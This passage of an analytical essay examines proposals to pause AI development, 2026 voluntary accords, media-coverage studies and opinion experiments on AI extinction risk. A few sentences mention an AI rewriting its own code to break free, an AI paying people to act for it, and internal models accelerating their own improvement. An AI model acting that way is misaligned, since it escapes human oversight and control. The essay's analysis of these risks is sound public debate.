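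Anthropic's public statements fit the table well, since a company can believe both that everyone should slow down and that it must not be the only one to do so. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that Anthropic suggested in June 2026 that the world might benefit from a slowdown if the company's peers worldwide agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's October share filing that it would not slow down alone. He also noted its claim that it would lose to its rivals without AI that improves AI.

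### Yudkowsky's enforced halt

In a March 2023 editorial in *Time*, Yudkowsky dismissed that month's open letter, which asked for a six-month pause, as too weak. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Under his plan, governments would shut down the big clusters of chips, track every chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. He argued that they should be willing to bomb a forbidden data centre in a country outside the agreement, even at some risk of nuclear war.

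In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares again call for a worldwide halt to large-scale work on general AI. They might exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to keep more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

The limit is set this low to try to deal with Hutson's inventor in a bedroom. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 410 in five years and about 5 in nine. But they also cite evidence that progress has been slower for small models, at about 1.5 times a year, which would leave the run needing about 13,000 chips after five years. A ban on large experiments would probably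 also slow the discovery of better algorithms, so the limit might hold for longer than the calculation implies.

Steven Levy, reviewing the book in *Wired*, found its proposed remedies even less likely than the extinction they are supposed to prevent. Adam Becker wrote in *The Atlantic* that Yudkowsky and Soares had not made a scientific case for their claims. A ban would also delay the medical advances Hutson mentioned, and governments would have to watch private computing closely to check compliance. The threat of air strikes is the hardest part to defend. Risking a nuclear war to stop a data centre makes sense only if one is very confident that the data centre would otherwise lead to something worse, and the evidence on self-improvement does not justify that confidence.

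### Who held back in 2026

Hutson expected no country to pause alone, and nothing governments agreed to in 2026 requires any country to pause. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Auditors might make it easier to check compliance with a future agreement to slow down, but the accord's deadlines do not themselves oblige a company to slow its research.

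The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is less demanding. Its signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings of serious incidents. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that the call has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. In terms of the table, several of the most important players have not even promised to pause, and those who race face no penalty.

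Competition law may make a private agreement harder still. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The suit is only an allegation and does not forbid companies to slow down alone, but it gives them a reason to be careful about doing so together. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

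Some restraint has come from people outside the AI race. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Residents can object to a nearby data centre without needing to trust China or a rival company. Their opposition can raise the cost of computing power, though developers can build elsewhere.

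*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Neither statement commits the company to a date or a limit.

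This counts against the strongest version of Hutson's pessimism, because companies with a great deal to gain from releasing a model are at least considering withholding it. But an unreleased model can still contribute to the feedback loop by writing code and running experiments inside the company while the public uses an older one, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

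## Studies of press coverage and public opinion in 2023

The public argument about pausing AI was about two months old when Hutson's essay appeared in May 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, had started it with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March that asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported the first signatories for Fortune on 29 March. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, which suggests that it circulated widely but does not measure what specialists thought.

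Yudkowsky's editorial in *Time* also came out in March. Around the beginning of May, Hinton left Google and began to speak publicly about the dangers of the technology he had helped create. Hutson's essay followed. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton. By June AI risk had also reached the cover of *Time*.

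Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) explained that the statement was only 22 words long because its signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. The signatures are therefore good evidence that prominent researchers were worried, but weak evidence for any particular scenario, including Hutson's. The statement did not call for a halt, so it did not make his remark that such calls were still rare enough to make news out of date.

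The New Yorker published a range of views that year. In *There Is No A.I.*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that people could control the new technology, "but first we have to stop mythologizing it". In June, judging by the date of insideHPC's *Should We, and Can We, Put the Brakes on Artificial Intelligence?* (2023), the magazine's radio programme broadcast interviews with Altman and Bengio. According to the summary of The New Yorker's *The Creator of ChatGPT on the Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, Altman called AI a tool that would speed up science, but told the host, David Remnick, that even people who dismiss the science-fiction stories could be alarmed at how fast society would have to change.

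Altman also told Remnick that an AI was very unlikely to rewrite its own code and break free. In the transcript from WNYC Studios, Bengio agreed about the systems of 2023 but called the future risk real and poorly understood. He had expected abilities like GPT-4's to take another 10 or 20 years, and human-level AI perhaps 50. Now he thought something smarter than people might arrive in as few as five. Like Hutson, he worried that even if careful scientists learned to build safe AI, somebody elsewhere could choose to build the dangerous kind. But he was more hopeful about governments, which he thought might cooperate out of self-interest, as the United States and the Soviet Union had on nuclear weapons. Hinton was gloomier in a later broadcast, WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, whose title quotes him as thinking it "far too late" to stop AI.

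In January, the editors of Asterisk, a magazine that takes AI risk seriously, expected persuading outsiders to care to be their hardest task. By June, Asterisk's *Why Worry?* described a "vibe shift" and named The New Yorker and the Financial Times as publishers of essays calling AI a catastrophic threat. It did not name Hutson, though his essay fits best. If the editors meant his essay, their description is stronger than the case he made in his interview, where he said that AGI may never arrive.

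### How news coverage changed

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, measured the shift on free news sites. They collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited English-language sites, including the BBC, CNN and the Daily Mail. The articles cover the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. A program labelled the kind of situation each sentence about AI described, such as a warning or a theft. Two people then read 400 sentences with danger-related labels, half from each period, and judged AI's role in each.

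| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of articles a month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with danger-related language | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger-related sentences that make AI the source of danger (first coder) | 35% | 64% |
| The same (second coder) | 31% | 67.5% |
| Articles that mention AGI | 15 | 100 |

The monthly average rose more than sixfold. (The paper's abstract gives "tenfold", which does not match its figures.) Together, the first two rows imply that about 50 articles a month used danger-related language before ChatGPT and about 377 did after, or seven and a half times as many. Most of that growth came from the increase in articles about AI, because the share with such language rose by only about a fifth.

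The bigger change was in how often AI was described as the source of the danger. The two coders disagreed on some sentences, but both found this about twice as often as before. The hand-coded sentences are more informative than the automatic labels because danger-related language can also describe AI as a remedy, for example when a bank uses it to catch fraud.

Ryazanov and colleagues trace the rise mainly to particular misuses, such as email fraud and cheating in exams, and to vague threats that the articles did not explain, so much of this danger was not the kind Hutson wrote about. The share of articles mentioning AGI stayed at about 1.9 percent, but their number rose from 15 to 100, so someone reading the news at random was much more likely to come across the idea.

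The researchers left out sites that require a subscription, including The New York Times and The Washington Post. The New Yorker is not one of the 18 sites they studied. They found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages and so exaggerate the increase. Their collection ends on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement, so it includes almost none of the coverage that followed.

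*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles that reported harms or risks of AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in 27 countries. Existential risks appeared in 7.24 percent of the articles, while 50.6 percent covered risks to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9 percent covered legal risks, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risks in 9.1 percent of their articles, compared with 6.8 percent for left-wing outlets.

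An AI model did the sorting. Allaham and colleagues checked 1,060 of its decisions and found about 15 percent plainly wrong. Errors on that scale probably don't explain the gap between 7 percent and 50 percent. But counting articles gives a magazine cover the same weight as a short item on an inside page, so the count may understate how much attention the extinction stories got.

### What the coverage did to opinion

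In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of threats to human survival, tested seven news items about AI and extinction on 350 Americans, 50 for each item. Participants listed three events they thought could wipe out humanity in the next century, both before and after reading or watching one item.

Before they saw anything, 12.3 percent of the April participants named AI, compared with 6.9 percent of a group that the Observatory had questioned in December 2022. This is a rise of 5.4 percentage points, or 78 percent. The Observatory's report gives the rise as 178 percent, but that is the new figure as a percentage of the old one. Chance could also have moved the April figure by about three points in either direction, and the December figure was uncertain too. The Observatory suggests that press coverage of ChatGPT may have caused the rise. That is plausible,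 but at least 80 percent of the April participants in every group had heard of ChatGPT, and using it may have impressed some of them more than any article.

The items had a clear immediate effect. The share of participants who gave AI more prominence in their second list ranged from about 30 percent for two Fox News items to 52 percent for an article in The Economist. For Yudkowsky's editorial, the figure was 48 percent, and it produced the largest average increase in people's estimates of the risk, 11 percentage points. With 50 people per item, the gap between The Economist and Yudkowsky amounts to two people. Anyone who has just read about AI causing extinction is also likely to think of it when asked for causes of extinction, so the test cannot show whether the worry lasted. The Observatory acknowledges that it measured only short-term effects.

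The survey also came before Hutson's essay, so it cannot show whether the essay changed anyone's mind. Some of his readers responded in the MetaFilter thread *Can We Stop Runaway A.I.?*, where people mark comments they like as "favorites". The thread shows which objections readers raised, but not how many people shared them, because the commenters chose to take part and people may favorite a comment because it is funny rather than because they agree with it.

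Many readers were scornful. "Of all the problems we have, this is not one," wrote one, in a comment that received 72 favorites. The same reader received 110 for remarking that the stock market is already a paperclip maximizer. Others thought the real danger was managers who believed the hype and replaced people with software. One cited a Rolling Stone story about a university instructor in Texas who had reportedly asked ChatGPT whether it had written his students' essays, believed its answer and threatened to fail the class.

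Several readers said that people could simply unplug a dangerous machine. Another replied that this might be hard once the public depended on the machine, which is close to Hutson's reason for doubting that people would give up computers. One reader raised a more searching objection, asking how an AI would acquire economic power when the law decides who can own property. The paperclip argument does move quickly from intelligence to power. Bengio's radio interview contains one possible answer, that an AI connected to the internet could pay people to do things for it, though it would still have to get the money.

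The essay also had defenders. One reader called the urge to play down AI "flat out denial". A computer scientist wrote that the consequences could be so large that even a small chance of them required great care. When somebody accused The New Yorker of wanting the disaster to happen, another reader pointed out that the essay gave Hutson's view, not the magazine's.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

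Many of the hostile comments rested on a complaint that critics of the industry were also making. On the day of the extinction statement, Emily Bender, one of the researchers readers had wanted to see in Hutson's essay, tweeted that "AI bros" shout "Look a monster!" to distract everyone from data theft, wasted energy, bias and the pollution of public information. Goudarzi (2023), who reported the tweet in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, wondered why companies so afraid of their technology kept releasing it. She wrote that AI is not a tsunami, and that if it is causing such worry, perhaps people should put the brakes on.

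Suspicion about motives is reasonable, because a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it. But people can sincerely warn about something they helped build. Mike Laws of the Columbia Journalism Review pointed out that Manhattan Project veterans founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The comparison fits Hinton, who had left Google, better than Altman, whose company was still selling chatbots.

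Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk distract readers from AI's present harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious each outcome would be.

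The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. In the third experiment, which was larger, with 4,800 people, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In every group of that experiment, participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

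This is good evidence against the idea that readers have a limited amount of worry and that reading about extinction uses it up. It does not settle the whole complaint, because Hoes and Gilardi measured what people thought after one sitting, while Bender also accused companies of diverting attention from their own practices. A minister with time for one AI bill, or a foundation with one grant to give, might still choose to address the distant danger instead of the present one, which an experiment with headlines cannot detect.

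The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, makes a different argument against the complaint. He responds to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called such talk fearmongering. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He takes commercial flying as a rough standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is around one in 12 million per flight, which he rounds to one in ten million. He argues that an AI that could end the species should be at least as safe as that. Anyone who dismisses the danger must therefore be extremely sure that it does not exist, and he doubts that the editors of *Nature* could have been.

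Price accepts the general objection that the principle would forbid almost anything if somebody imagined a bad enough outcome, but he replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Those probabilities are largely guesses, which Bareis and colleagues objected to in the academic literature. Price's argument is therefore a strong reason to investigate the danger, but a much weaker guide to how much front-page coverage it deserves. He also sees no need to choose between present and future risks. Neither did the editors of Asterisk, who wrote that they worried about privacy, inequality and jobs as well as the end of life on earth.

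### Whether warnings of extinction move people to act

People may believe a warning without acting on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The survey used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This made them choose between messages, whereas people who rate messages one at a time can call them all important.

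Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These explanations are guesses, because the test measured which messages people preferred but not why. An apparent counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion. The researchers respond that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, while nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

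The researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues and wanted to mobilise people, so they had a reason to find out which messages work. Their results reflect poorly on campaigns about extinction. But they overstate this when they call existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics", since it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. A low rank also means that other messages were more persuasive, and this one may still have had an effect. Participants were also only saying what they would do, which is easier than doing it.
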